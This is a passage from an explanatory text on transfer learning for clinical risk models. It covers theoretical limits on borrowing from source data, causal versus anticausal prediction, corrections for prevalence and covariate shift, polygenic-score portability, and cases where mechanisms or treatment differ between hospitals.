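The floor depends on the part of the difference between populations that the target data cannot correct. In *Adaptive transfer learning*, Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021) give the example of screening for a disease such as breast cancer. The source covers many people but counts someone as at risk only if a test showed it. The target is a small random sample in which everybody was tested. Suppose 40% of the at-risk people in the source were tested, whatever their other characteristics. Every source risk is then 40% of the true risk, so a true risk of 50% appears as 20%. The source still ranks people correctly, so the target records are needed only to find the new cut-off.

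In this model, the effective sample size is the number of source records times the square of the slope that relates source risk to target risk. The slope is 0.4 here, so 10,000 source records count as about 1,600. If testing rates vary by region or income, each group needs its own cut-off, which takes more target records to estimate. Any difference that remains after this correction limits the model's accuracy, however many source records there are. For example, if source risks deviate from the assumed relationship by up to 4 percentage points, the target risk is uncertain by up to 10 points (4 divided by 0.4). The model may then misclassify people whose true risk is within about 10 points of 50%.

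Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, reached a similar conclusion for outcomes measured on a scale, such as length of stay. They split the difference between the source and target curves into a polynomial, which the target data can estimate, and a remainder. For transfer to improve the rate, the average size of the remainder has to be below

n^(−b/(2b + k))

where n is now the number of target records. The source also has to be much larger than the target or have a smoother curve. With one predictor and b at 1, the limit is about 0.1 for 1,000 target records and 0.05 for 10,000. A source with a fixed remainder therefore stops being useful once the target has enough data, as happens with pooling.

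Suppose the target has 1,000 records and the remainder is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the squared error from target data alone is about 0.01, and unlimited source data would reduce it to about 0.002. Half of that 0.002 comes from the remainder and half from estimating the polynomial. In one of Cai and Pu's simulations, with 200 target observations, the benefit levelled off once the source had more than about 2,400 observations.

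### Many sources, and no way to tell which are good

Each of the 27 hospitals in the Connecticut suicide study could borrow from about 67 million combinations of the other 26. If a hospital knew how the sources ranked by transfer exponent, it would need to consider only 27 combinations: no source, the best one, the best two, and so on. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, proved that a method given such a ranking comes close to the best possible rate without knowing the exponents. The ranking can be approximate, because misordering sources does little harm when they all belong in the pool or all belong outside it.

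Without the ranking of sources, the gain can disappear. Their no-free-lunch theorem covers cases where every source has the same best classifier as the target, and where enough sources are good that a method with the ranking could make the excess error as small as desired. No method that has only the data can still guarantee a better rate than the target records alone would give. In the proof, the bad sources greatly outnumber the good ones, and records from the bad sources look just as trustworthy as the rest.

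The theorem applies when there are very many sources with few records each. The number of records per source has to be below 2/β − 1, where β is 0 for the noisiest problems and 1 for the cleanest. If β is 0.1, each source can have at most 18 records. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) extends the result to sources of any size, but the number of sources then has to grow exponentially with the number of records in each. Neither theorem probably applies to a few dozen hospitals with thousands of patients each.

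*The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Chakraborty and Maity, 2026) shows that even with only two sources, not knowing which one matches the target can increase the error in estimating averages or coefficients. Suppose the average stay is 5.0 days at hospital A and 5.2 days at hospital B, each estimated from 100,000 records, and the target hospital's true average equals that of A or B. With 100 local records and a standard deviation of four days, the local average has a standard error of 0.4 days, which is too large to show which hospital matches. If the target hospital knew, it could use the matching hospital's average, with a squared error of about 0.00016. Otherwise, it can choose 5.1 days, with a squared error of 0.01 either way, and no method can do much better in both cases. This is about 60 times the error with the match known, but still far below the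 0.16 from using local records alone, so transfer still helps.

In general, Chakraborty and Maity find that the worst-case penalty for not knowing which source is closer to the target population grows in proportion to the number of records per source divided by the product of the number of local records and the number of coefficients. With 100,000 records per source, 500 local records and 20 coefficients, this ratio is 10. The penalty is not substantial when the ratio is below 1.

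Even under these theorems, extra sources do harm only when a hospital uses them badly, because it can always ignore them. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct two populations with the same best classifier in which pooling a small target sample with a large enough source sample leaves the error at least 25 percentage points above that classifier's. A classifier trained only on target records would keep improving as those records accumulated. Pooling does nearly as well as any method when the best classifier is the same everywhere and outcomes contain little noise. It also has a useful guarantee if a fixed share of all the records comes from good sources.

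### Why the formulas give no figure for a real hospital

A rate cannot show whether transfer is negative, because a method whose error was always twice that of the local-only model would have the same rate. Chakraborty and Maity can therefore conclude that a hospital with a single source never loses much accuracy by not knowing how different that source is, even though no rule beats the local average at every value of d. Their conclusion allows the error to be larger by a constant and a logarithmic factor, and the loss from negative transfer can be within those factors.

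The allowance can be very large. Cai and Pu's upper bound on the error includes the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of target records, a factor of about five million for 1,000 records. In their simulations, transfer had stopped helping by the time the remainder reached about 0.015, whereas the formula with its constant set to 1 would put the limit near 0.1.

The exponents are no easier to obtain. To estimate r, a hospital would have to compare the excess errors of near-optimal classifiers in both populations without knowing which classifier is best. Even the correct r would describe only the worst case, so a particular source may be worth much more. The theorems also assume independent records, but repeated measurements on the same patient are not independent. Cai and Wei also assume that neither population is sparse anywhere in the range of predictor values the two populations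 share.

The classification results are also hard to apply in medicine because they count errors using a risk cutoff of 50%. Suicide attempts were so rare at the Connecticut hospitals that a classifier predicting none would be wrong about very few patients. Its excess error would be close to zero, but it would be useless for deciding whom to help. The theorems also give no effective sample size for the AUROC or calibration. For those, a hospital needs learning curves, which plot a model's measured performance against the number of local records.

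## What stays valid when the mix of people changes but the mechanisms do not?

A hospital can't measure the exponents in these theorems, but its doctors often know which variables cause which, and this helps them judge which parts of a source model will still be right for their patients. The reasoning starts from the principle of independent mechanisms, which says that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that produces its effect contain no information about each other, so if one differs between two populations, that is no reason to expect the other to differ too. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) works out what the principle implies for machine learning. One of its examples is splicing, an editing step between a gene and the protein it codes for. Genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery is probably much the same,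 so a model that predicts splicing from a genetic sequence has a fair chance of working in another species.

The principle concerns mechanisms, not variables, so we cannot test it as we would test a correlation between two variables. Medicine still relies on it. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues point out in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) that anyone who gives a treatment assumes that changing one mechanism in the body leaves the others unchanged.

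The principle applies only to the probability of an effect given its causes. The probability of a cause given its effect depends on both the mechanism and how common the cause is, so it changes when either does. It therefore matters whether a model predicts an outcome from its causes or from its effects.

### A commoner exposure and a rarer disease

Suppose an exposure such as smoking raises the risk of a disease from 5% to 20%, and that 10% of people in the source population are exposed, compared with 40% in the target population. The disease is more common in the target population (11% compared with 6.5%), but the risks for exposed and unexposed people are the same in both. A source model that has learned these two risks therefore needs no change. Its AUROC still rises from 0.61 to 0.68, because a randomly chosen person with the disease and one without it now differ in exposure more often.

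Now suppose that a disease causes a positive test. Sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, is 0.9, and so is specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. In a source population where half the people are ill, 1,000 people produce 450 true positives and 50 false ones, so the risk after a positive test is 90%. In a target population where 5% are ill, 1,000 people produce 45 true positives and 95 false ones, so the risk is 32%. After a negative test, the risk is 10% in the source and 0.6% in the target. Both of the source model's predictions are therefore far too high for the target population, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

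Bayes' rule gives the correction:

log-odds of disease given the result = log-odds of the prevalence + log of the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the proportion of ill people with a given test result divided by the proportion of healthy people with that result. It is part of the mechanism, so it stays the same in both populations. For a positive test it is 9, and its logarithm is 2.20. The prevalence term falls from 0 to −2.94. Adding −2.94 to the source model's log-odds changes a predicted risk of 90% to 32% and one of 10% to 0.6%, which are correct for the new population. Adding the same number also corrects a model with many predictors, provided the populations differ only in prevalence.

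Without the correction, the model would predict risk less accurately than a doctor who told every patient that their risk was 5%. The average squared difference between predicted and true risk would be 0.054 for the model and 0.012 for the doctor. With the correction, the model's error would be zero. So a model that fails badly on direct transfer may need only one new number, and discarding it could be a serious mistake. If the small hospital had 100 patients, about 14 would test positive, and an estimate of their risk from local data alone would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If a disease registry put the prevalence at 5%, the corrected model would give their risk without any local patient data.

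If the hospital knows the test's sensitivity and specificity, it may be able to work out the prevalence without a registry, from the share of patients who test positive. That share is 0.1 + 0.8 × prevalence, so a share of 14% implies a prevalence of 5%. The general condition, given by Schölkopf and colleagues, is that different prevalences produce different distributions of predictors. Records without outcomes are therefore informative in anticausal prediction. In causal prediction, they can't improve a correctly specified model, because the distribution of the predictors contains no information about the risk at given predictor values.

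Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the correction on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They trained neural networks, then resampled the test images so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the class frequencies moved away from those in the development data. Temperature scaling, a popular method that only widens or narrows the spread of predicted risks, did not fix this. When they added a shift for each class, fitted to development data weighted to match the target's prevalences, the calibration error stayed close to zero. The average loss from wrong decisions fell by 25%, and small errors in the assumed prevalences did little harm. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

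These results come from resampling, so images of each class looked the same before and after the shift. The experiment shows that the correction works when only the prevalence differs, but not how often two real hospitals differ only in prevalence.

### Which measure of performance should hold

Van Amsterdam generalises the two examples by defining a shift in case-mix as a change in the distribution of the cause, whether that is the predictors X or the outcome Y. The AUROC compares predictions for people with and without the outcome, so it depends on the distribution of X given Y. Calibration depends on the risk of Y given X. A shift in case-mix therefore preserves calibration and generally alters the AUROC when X causes Y, and does the reverse when Y causes X.

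| | Causal prediction | Anticausal prediction | A third variable causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Prognosis | Diagnosis | Lung cancer from yellow fingers |
| What differs between populations | Distribution of the predictors | Prevalence of the outcome | Distribution of the third variable |
| Calibration | Holds | Changes | Changes |
| Discrimination | Usually changes | Holds | Changes |

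His proof for causal prediction requires perfect calibration in the source at every combination of predictor values. For example, a model that is right on average but overestimates risk in people with diabetes will look less well calibrated in a diabetes clinic, even if the mechanism is the same. The proof also requires every kind of patient in the target to appear in the source.

A fall in a prognostic model's AUROC is therefore weak evidence against the model, because the new patients may just have risks similar to one another, which makes them hard to rank. A marked loss of calibration is more worrying. For a diagnostic model, by contrast, a loss of calibration is expected and a fall in the AUROC needs an explanation. Van Amsterdam also argues that stable calibration and stable discrimination together are less reassuring than they look, because they suggest that the populations hardly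 differed. A model has passed a harder test if one measure changed and the other did not.

He checked one of these predictions against a published review of cardiovascular models, using 1,170 validation studies of 342 models. For each study, he calculated the relative change in how far the AUROC was above 0.5. As predicted, this change varied more among prognostic models, with a variance 8.2 times that among diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But the diagnostic figure comes from only 16 validations of 11 models, and the review had no data on calibration, so he couldn't test the other half of the theory. Diagnosis is also only a rough stand-in for anticausal prediction, because many diagnostic models include causes of the disease, such as age, and systematic reviews have found that the sensitivity and specificity of tests vary with prevalence.

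### Predicting cognitive impairment from causes and from effects

Piccininni and colleagues used Alzheimer's disease to illustrate the difference between causal and anticausal prediction. APOE ε4, a gene variant, helps to cause the disease. A model that predicts the disease from the variant alone is still the best available guess in a population where the variant is rarer, because a change in the variant's frequency is no evidence that its effect has changed. High tau protein in the spinal fluid is a consequence of the disease process. If high tau is rarer in the new population, the risk given high tau has probably changed too, and a model that predicts the disease from tau will probably be miscalibrated.

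Both examples are purely theoretical, and the simulation in the same paper examines only the choice of predictors within one population. Piccininni and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets from random causal diagrams, each with 25 variables and 10,000 records. They measured calibration by the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the datasets where they could compare every method, the gap was 0.0221 for models that used only the outcome's direct causes and 0.0196 for models that also used its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. The models limited to direct causes were therefore slightly worse calibrated in the source population, by about a quarter of a percentage point.

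The evidence on transport comes from Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*. They drew a causal diagram of 17 variables and estimated the strength of each arrow using data on 1,737 people from an Alzheimer's study in the United States and Canada. They used the fitted equations to generate six artificial populations of 10,000 people each. One was for training and one for testing in the same setting. The other four represented new settings: two where the average age was 35 or 65 instead of 73, one where 5% of people carried APOE ε4 instead of 47%, and one where a different process determined tau levels. They repeated this 10,000 times.

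The outcome was cognitive impairment. Its direct causes in the diagram included age, APOE ε4 and tau, and its effects included brain volumes and the score on a short cognitive test. Piccininni and colleagues had treated tau as an effect because their outcome was the disease process behind the impairment, so the direction of an arrow can depend on how one defines the outcome.

The calibration results matched the theory. In the setting with an average age of 35, the gap between predicted and observed risk grew by 0.009 for a logistic regression that used the direct causes and by 0.300 for one that used the effects. A typical prediction from the effects was off by about 30 percentage points. But in the setting with less APOE ε4, the two models differed by only 0.008. When Fehr and colleagues changed the process behind tau, the model with the direct causes lost no calibration, because tau levels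 had changed but their effect on impairment had not. A model that used only age, sex and APOE ε4 did lose calibration. Part of age's effect on impairment passes through tau, so the risk at a given age changed when the link between age and tau did. A model that uses a cause of the outcome can therefore become unreliable if it leaves out the steps between them.

Discrimination showed no consistent trend. With the effects as predictors, the AUROC fell by 0.02 in the youngest setting and rose by 0.03 in the settings with an average age of 65 and with altered tau. With the direct causes as predictors, it hardly changed. This pattern differs from van Amsterdam's table, where discrimination should hold for effects and may change for causes, but his result for anticausal prediction assumes that the populations differ only in the prevalence of the outcome. In Fehr and colleagues' diagram, age causes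 the outcome and also acts directly on some of its effects, so neither discrimination nor calibration has to hold. Van Amsterdam describes their setting as a mixture of the causal and anticausal cases.

The prevalence figures support this reading. In the youngest setting, impairment fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%, a shift in log-odds of −0.08. Correcting for so small a shift would remove almost none of the 30-percentage-point errors. The errors arose because young people have larger brain volumes and better test scores due to their age, and these lowered the model's predicted risk of impairment. Correcting for prevalence works when the predictors differ between populations only because the disease is more or less common, a condition that few symptoms or scans meet exactly.

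A model with all the predictors had the best AUROC in every setting. In the youngest setting, its calibration gap grew by 0.031, far less than that of the model with effects alone. A hospital that mainly needs to rank patients could reasonably include the effects. The pattern for causes was also less clear with random forests and boosted trees, which were poorly calibrated even in the source setting, so stable calibration would be of little use with them.

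### Conditions for using a source model under covariate shift

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) states that source data are enough to build a model for the target if the populations differ only by covariate shift and have overlap, meaning that any combination of predictor values found in the target is also possible in the source.

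Fehr and colleagues' youngest simulated population, the 35-year-olds, breaks the second condition because the Alzheimer's study enrolled only people between 55 and 90. The model with direct causes stayed calibrated in this group only because the simulation used the same equations at every age. In those equations, older age slightly reduced the likelihood of impairment, which contradicts medical knowledge. Fehr and colleagues suspect that the study's narrow age range was responsible. The source data could not have shown whether the model would apply to real 35-year-olds.

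If both conditions hold and the model has the right form, fitting it to the source data in the usual way is also best for the target. If the form is wrong, the populations' different mix of patients matters again. A straight line through a curved relationship can fit well only over part of the range, and ordinary fitting chooses the part where the source has most patients. The remedy is to weight each source patient by

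density of the patient's predictor values in the target / density in the source

so that the model fits best where the target's patients are. To estimate the weights, a hospital can train a second model to predict which population a record comes from, which requires the target's predictors but none of its outcomes. Ploddi and colleagues describe versions that use penalised logistic regression and random forests for this step.

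Steingrimsson and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with one predictor, a curved relationship and more high values in the target than in the source. These are the average squared errors in the target over 10,000 runs:

| Model | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct curve | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line | 66.3 | 58.0 |

About 45 of each figure is noise in the outcomes, which no model could predict. Weighting therefore removed well over a third of the straight line's avoidable error, but slightly increased the correct curve's avoidable error, because unequal weights waste some of the data. A hospital rarely knows whether its model has the right form. Schölkopf and colleagues add that even a flexible method may need adapting, since with limited data it tends to choose a simple function that fits best where the source has most records.

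Even the correct curve had about twice as much squared error in the target as in the source, where it was 22.5. The relationship was the same, but outcomes were noisier at high values of the predictor, which were more common in the target. A published error rate can therefore be far too optimistic for a new population even when both conditions hold. Steingrimsson and colleagues corrected for this by applying the same weights to the errors on source test records, which recovered the target's error almost exactly without any target outcomes.

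Weighting corrects only for characteristics recorded in both populations. *Beyond reweighting*, which concerns treatment effects rather than risk models, reports that adjusting for observed characteristics often fails to explain the differences between study sites. Prediction models can have the same problem. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examined survival models for people whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The models' calibration varied substantially between cohorts, possibly because of differences in care and in unmeasured factors.

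### When a hospital knows only that prevalence differs

A hospital often knows how common a disease is among its patients but not why its prevalence differs from that in the source population. In the smoking example, correcting the model for prevalence would have been a mistake. The log-odds of the prevalence rose by 0.58, and adding this to the model's intercept would have raised an exposed person's predicted risk from 20% to 31%, when the true risk was still 20%. Recalibrating the intercept on enough local patients would have avoided the error, because this method compares outcomes with predicted risks, and these already matched.

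Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, examine this choice with a model of sufficient component causes, in which a disease occurs once a complete set of causes is present. Their example is BRCA1, a gene in which certain mutations raise the risk of breast cancer. In their model, a woman gets cancer if she has either the mutation or an alternative cause, and also has a factor necessary in both cases, such as whatever turns an early growth malignant. The mutation is an imperfect marker because women also differ in the other two causes.

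A doctor who uses the source risks unchanged implicitly assumes that populations differ only in how many women carry the mutation. One who corrects for prevalence assumes that the marker's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. For a marker that is a cause of the disease, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found no simple way for the three causes to vary that keeps both sensitivity and specificity constant. They propose a third method for a doctor who knows only the two prevalences. The doctor multiplies the odds of all three causes by the same factor, chosen to match the target's prevalence, and recalculates the risks.

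In a numerical example with an unrealistically common disease, prevalence rises from 47% in the source population to 62% in the target. All three causes are more frequent in the target, though not by the same factor.

| | Risk with the marker | Risk without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| True risk in the source | 75% | 38% |
| True risk in the target | 80% | 53% |
| Source risks used unchanged | 75% | 38% |
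| Corrected for prevalence | 85% | 53% |
| Same factor for all three causes | 83% | 51% |

In this example, the unchanged risks are clearly the least accurate, and the other two methods come close to the truth. The example favours those two methods because the causes all moved in the same direction. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several scenarios. When only the marker's frequency differed, the unchanged risks were exactly right. When all the causes tended to rise and fall together, correcting for prevalence generally worked better than leaving the risks unchanged, and the new method worked better still. In some other scenarios, correcting for prevalence made the predictions worse. The researchers have not yet tested the new method on real patients.

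The same reasoning limits the correction for diagnostic tests. Other conditions can produce a positive result, and some ill people lack whatever the test needs to detect the disease. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same only if these causes of false results are equally common in both populations. A hospital that sees more patients with a second disease that triggers the test will have more false positives, and correcting for the prevalence of the first disease won't remove them.

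### Adapting with fewer local examples

When a hospital has to update a model, the number of local patients it needs can depend on which quantities the model estimates. A model of a disease and a test can use the prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity, which follow the causal direction from disease to test result. It can instead use the share of positive tests, the risk after a positive test and the risk after a negative one. Both sets of three numbers fit the source population equally well. But if only the prevalence changes, the hospital has to re-estimate just one number in the first set and all three in the second.

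Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, studied the same contrast with more categories. If a cause and its effect each take N values and only the cause's distribution changes, a model factored in the causal direction has N − 1 numbers to re-estimate (9 when N is 10), while a model factored the other way has N² − 1 (99 when N is 10). They trained both kinds of model on plentiful data, changed the distribution of the cause, and let the models adapt to one new example at a time. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model adapted faster, and its advantage was greatest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data, the two models became equally good, so the benefit is limited to cases like a hospital with very few local records.

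The experiment scored how well each model described both variables together. A hospital that only wants to predict the effect from the cause has nothing to re-estimate in this case, because the mechanism is unchanged. Being able to re-estimate only part of the model helps mostly with diagnosis, where the hospital can keep its model of how the disease produces symptoms and update only how common the disease is.

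Counting parameters doesn't fully explain the result, because the update method can change many parameters as quickly as a few. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, showed that speed depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move. They proved that when the cause's distribution changes, the squared distance is at least N times as large for the model factored in the wrong direction. They also tested the opposite change, in which the effect gets a new distribution that doesn't depend on the cause. The model factored in the wrong direction then adapted faster in one set of simulations, which used 20 values per variable and drew the starting distributions as Bengio and colleagues had.

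## What goes wrong when causal mechanisms differ between populations?

Corrections for prevalence and case-mix work only if the relevant mechanism is the same in both populations. If it differs, some of the source model's weights are wrong for the target. Populations can differ in how strongly a predictor affects the outcome, how the predictors relate to unrecorded causes, how doctors treat patients, who gets into the records, and which hospital-specific artifacts appear in the data.

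A model can also fail at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to the patients there. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training records, so it does badly on new patients from the source hospital too. Information leaks occur when a model is trained on information it won't have in use. For example, a model for predicting sepsis might be trained on records that include antibiotics prescribed after the diagnosis. It will do very well on the source hospital's test records, which also include those prescriptions, but worse when used at either hospital. Two hospitals may also define sepsis differently or report a blood test in different units. Researchers can guard against these errors by testing the model on source patients it has never seen, removing anything recorded after the moment of prediction, and checking that each variable means the same thing in both places. If the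 model still does much worse at the target hospital, the populations probably differ.

### A predictor has a different effect

In the simplest diagram, one arrow runs from a predictor to the outcome and another from the hospital to the outcome. The second arrow means that the predictor's effect on the outcome can differ between hospitals. For example, smoking adds more to the risk of lung cancer among people who have worked with asbestos. A model trained in a shipbuilding town without data on asbestos exposure would therefore overestimate how much smoking adds to the risk in most other places.

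Suppose an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 5% to 20% in the source population, but only from 5% to 10% in the target. The source model predicts the correct risk for unexposed people in the target population, but its prediction for exposed people is 10 percentage points too high, a squared error of 0.01. An estimate from n exposed local patients has a variance of 0.09/n, so it has a lower expected squared error than the source model when n is greater than nine. Intercept recalibration would reduce the error for exposed people, but it would also push the predicted risk for unexposed people below the correct 5%.

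The diagram alone can't show whether intercept recalibration will work, because it would have the same two arrows if everyone's log-odds were lower by the same amount in the target population.

### An unrecorded cause relates differently to the predictors

A predictor's weight learned in the source population can be wrong for the target even when the outcome has the same causal mechanism in both. Suppose that at two hospitals the risk of death is 0.4 with severe disease and 0.1 without it. Neither hospital records severity, but both record whether a patient was transferred from another hospital. The source is a specialist centre that receives other hospitals' sickest patients, so 80% of its transferred patients have severe disease, compared with 20% of the rest. The target is a community hospital that takes patients back once they are recovering, so 20% of its transferred patients have severe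 disease, compared with 80% of the rest.

| | Share with severe disease | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Source, with X | 80% | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 |
| Source, without X | 20% | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 |
| Target, with X | 20% | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 |
| Target, without X | 80% | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 |

In the diagram, arrows run from severity to death and X, and from the hospital to X. X has no effect on death and helps predict it only because X is associated with severity. The difference in risk between patients with and without X equals the effect of severity (0.3) multiplied by the difference in the proportion of each group with severe disease. The difference in proportions is 0.6 in the source and −0.6 in the target, so the association between X and death changes sign.

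If half the patients at each hospital have X, the source model's AUROC is 0.62 at the source and 0.38 at the target, which is worse than guessing. Its predicted risks at the target have an average squared error of 0.032, four times the error from predicting a 25% risk for every patient. A local-only model trained on just 12 patients, six of them with X, would be more accurate on average than the source model.

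Checking the prevalence would not reveal the problem, because 25% of patients die at both hospitals, and intercept recalibration would not change the model. Logistic recalibration on enough local data would set b to −1 and correct the model, but only because X is its sole predictor. If the model also used age, and age had the same effect at both hospitals, no value of b could reverse the effect of X without also changing the effect of age. Recording severity is a better remedy. A model that included severity would give X no weight and predict risk correctly at both hospitals, because the populations would then differ only by covariate shift.

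### Genetic risk scores

Genetic risk scores rely heavily on variants that have no effect of their own on the trait. A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in a large study. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a non-causal variant can predict the trait by tagging a causal one nearby. How strongly two neighbouring variants are correlated depends on a population's history. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* explains that a variant that is a good tag in one ancestry may be a weak proxy in another. Suppose the correlation between a tag and its causal variant is 0.9 in the source population and 0.3 in the target. All else being equal, the tag explains only (0.3/0.9)², or about 11%, as much of the variation in the trait in the target as it did in the source.

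Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, tested polygenic scores for smoking and drinking on 217,812 people in the United States. The scores came from studies of up to 2.7 million people of European ancestries. On average, the scores kept 36.0% of their accuracy in Europeans when applied to people of American ancestries (a genetic category that mostly covers people with roots in Latin America), 22.5% in people of East Asian ancestries and 3.8% in people of African ancestries. Using a formula that assumes causal effects are the same in every population, they attributed 56%, 67% and 84% of these losses, respectively, to differences in how genetic variants correlate with one another and, to a lesser extent, in how common the variants are.

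They also looked at parts of the genome where DNA rarely recombines, so correlations between variants are more alike across populations. Variants from these parts transferred better, as the explanation predicts. But these variants kept only 32% of their accuracy in American, 26% in East Asian and 2.7% in African ancestries, so weak tags can't be the whole explanation.

Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) examined 54 traits in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, European scores kept an average of 54% of their accuracy in South Asian, 31% in East Asian and 28% in African ancestries. Differences in correlations and frequencies explained about 83% of the loss in African ancestries, much as in the smoking and drinking study, but only about a third in East Asian and a quarter in South Asian ancestries.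 Saunders and colleagues' estimate of two-thirds for East Asian ancestries rests on just two traits, so the lower figure is probably more reliable. Much of the loss in Asian populations must then have other causes, such as genetic effects that depend on the environment.

Some of the weights may not reflect genetic effects, because ordinary genetic studies can mix a variant's effect with the effects of the family background and social conditions that tend to accompany it. Studies within families avoid most of this problem. Alemu and colleagues found that, for body mass index, a score with weights from family studies kept 34% of its accuracy in African ancestries, whereas the standard score kept 5%. They found no other clear improvement, and for most traits the two kinds of score transferred about equally well.

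Genetic distance from the source population predicts a polygenic score's average accuracy in a group much better than its accuracy for an individual. When Saunders and colleagues divided people into 20 groups by their distance from the European sample, the correlation between distance and accuracy for taking up smoking was −0.96. But *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* reports that distance only weakly predicts accuracy for individuals, and that socioeconomic measures predict it about as well.

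Transfer can lose accuracy without being negative, but it was negative for alcohol consumption in East Asians. A variant of the gene ALDH2 strongly affects how the body handles alcohol. It is common in East Asian ancestries but extremely rare elsewhere, so a European study can't estimate the variant's weight in a prediction score. In East Asians, a score built from 160,775 people of East Asian ancestries predicted alcohol consumption far better than one built from 2.4 million Europeans.

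### Cardiac arrest patients with missing predictors

Sometimes the source hospital recorded the important cause and the target did not. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*, faced this problem when predicting which patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital would be discharged with good brain function. Their source was a North American registry of 9,755 patients, and their targets were registries in Singapore (5,933 patients), Japan (64,262) and Korea (8,484). All four recorded the patient's age and sex, the heart's initial rhythm, and whether anyone saw the collapse or gave CPR. The source also recorded the ambulance's response time, the dose of adrenaline and the acidity of the blood, which the researchers treated as entirely missing from the Asian registries.

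Those three predictors raised the AUROC in the source by about 0.07, and a model can't easily fill in their values because the shared predictors hardly predict them. A model that leaves them out absorbs their average influence in North America, just as the weight on X absorbed the influence of severity. Good outcomes were also much rarer in Asia (3.1% to 4.2%) than in the source (19.3%).

Li and colleagues' method, DRUM, assumes that patients with the same values of all the predictors, including those missing in the target, have the same chance of a good outcome everywhere. It trains one neural network on the source with every predictor, and a second network generates values of the missing predictors for the target's patients. These values may depart from the source's pattern by a limited amount. Within that limit, DRUM uses the departure that brings the predicted chances closest to zero,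 which it treats as the worst case. Each patient's prediction is the average over many generated values, and a final step corrects for errors in the first network. Training uses no outcomes from the target, although the researchers used a small set of Singapore outcomes to choose the settings.

DRUM's calibration error in each country was at least 45% lower than that of the best of ten alternatives, none of which had access to the missing predictors. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of a good outcome and what happened (1 for a good outcome, 0 otherwise). Lower is better. The North American model here is a network that uses only the shared predictors.

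| | Singapore | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, DRUM | 0.0320 | 0.0315 | 0.0359 |
| Brier score, best alternative | 0.0437 | 0.0319 | 0.0363 |
| Brier score, local-only network | 0.0284 | 0.0295 | 0.0338 |
| AUROC, DRUM | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.853 |
| AUROC, North American model | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.909 |
| AUROC, local-only network | 0.830 | 0.864 | 0.879 |

The local-only networks had better Brier scores than DRUM in all three countries. Li and colleagues tested them on a fifth of each registry, so small differences are weak evidence, and a country without outcome data couldn't have trained them. But the results give a country with such data no reason to prefer DRUM. In Singapore, predicting a chance of about 3% for every patient would have produced roughly the same Brier score as DRUM.

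The method's success at calibration may also be partly luck. It pulls predictions towards zero, and good outcomes were rarer in all three targets than in North America. Had they been more common, the same pull would have made calibration worse. None of the ten alternatives simply adjusted the North American model to the local prevalence, which would have been a natural comparison because the model ranked patients in Singapore and Korea at least as well as the local network did. The central assumption is also doubtful, because Li and colleagues mention care after the arrest as one reason for the difference in outcomes, and none of the predictors measures it.

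### Doctors treat patients differently

Treatment lies between many predictors and the outcome. In the diagram, arrows run from the predictor to the treatment, from the treatment to the outcome, and from the hospital to the treatment.

Suppose pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients on an ordinary ward, and intensive care would reduce the 20% to 5%. If the source hospital sends every patient with asthma straight to intensive care, its records show a risk of 5% with asthma and 10% without. A model trained on them treats asthma as a sign of low risk. At a target hospital that keeps these patients on the ward, the model predicts 5% for people whose risk is 20%. It would do the most damage if doctors used it to choose whom to send home. The biology is the same in both places, and the source model correctly describes how patients fare under the source hospital's care.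 (Some outcomes, such as readmission, are partly decisions by the hospital, and treatment policy affects these even more directly.)

### Records include different people

A hospital's database contains only people who came to the hospital, and often only those whom a doctor chose to test. The causal diagram needs an extra node for whether a person is in the data, with an arrow from each factor that affects selection.

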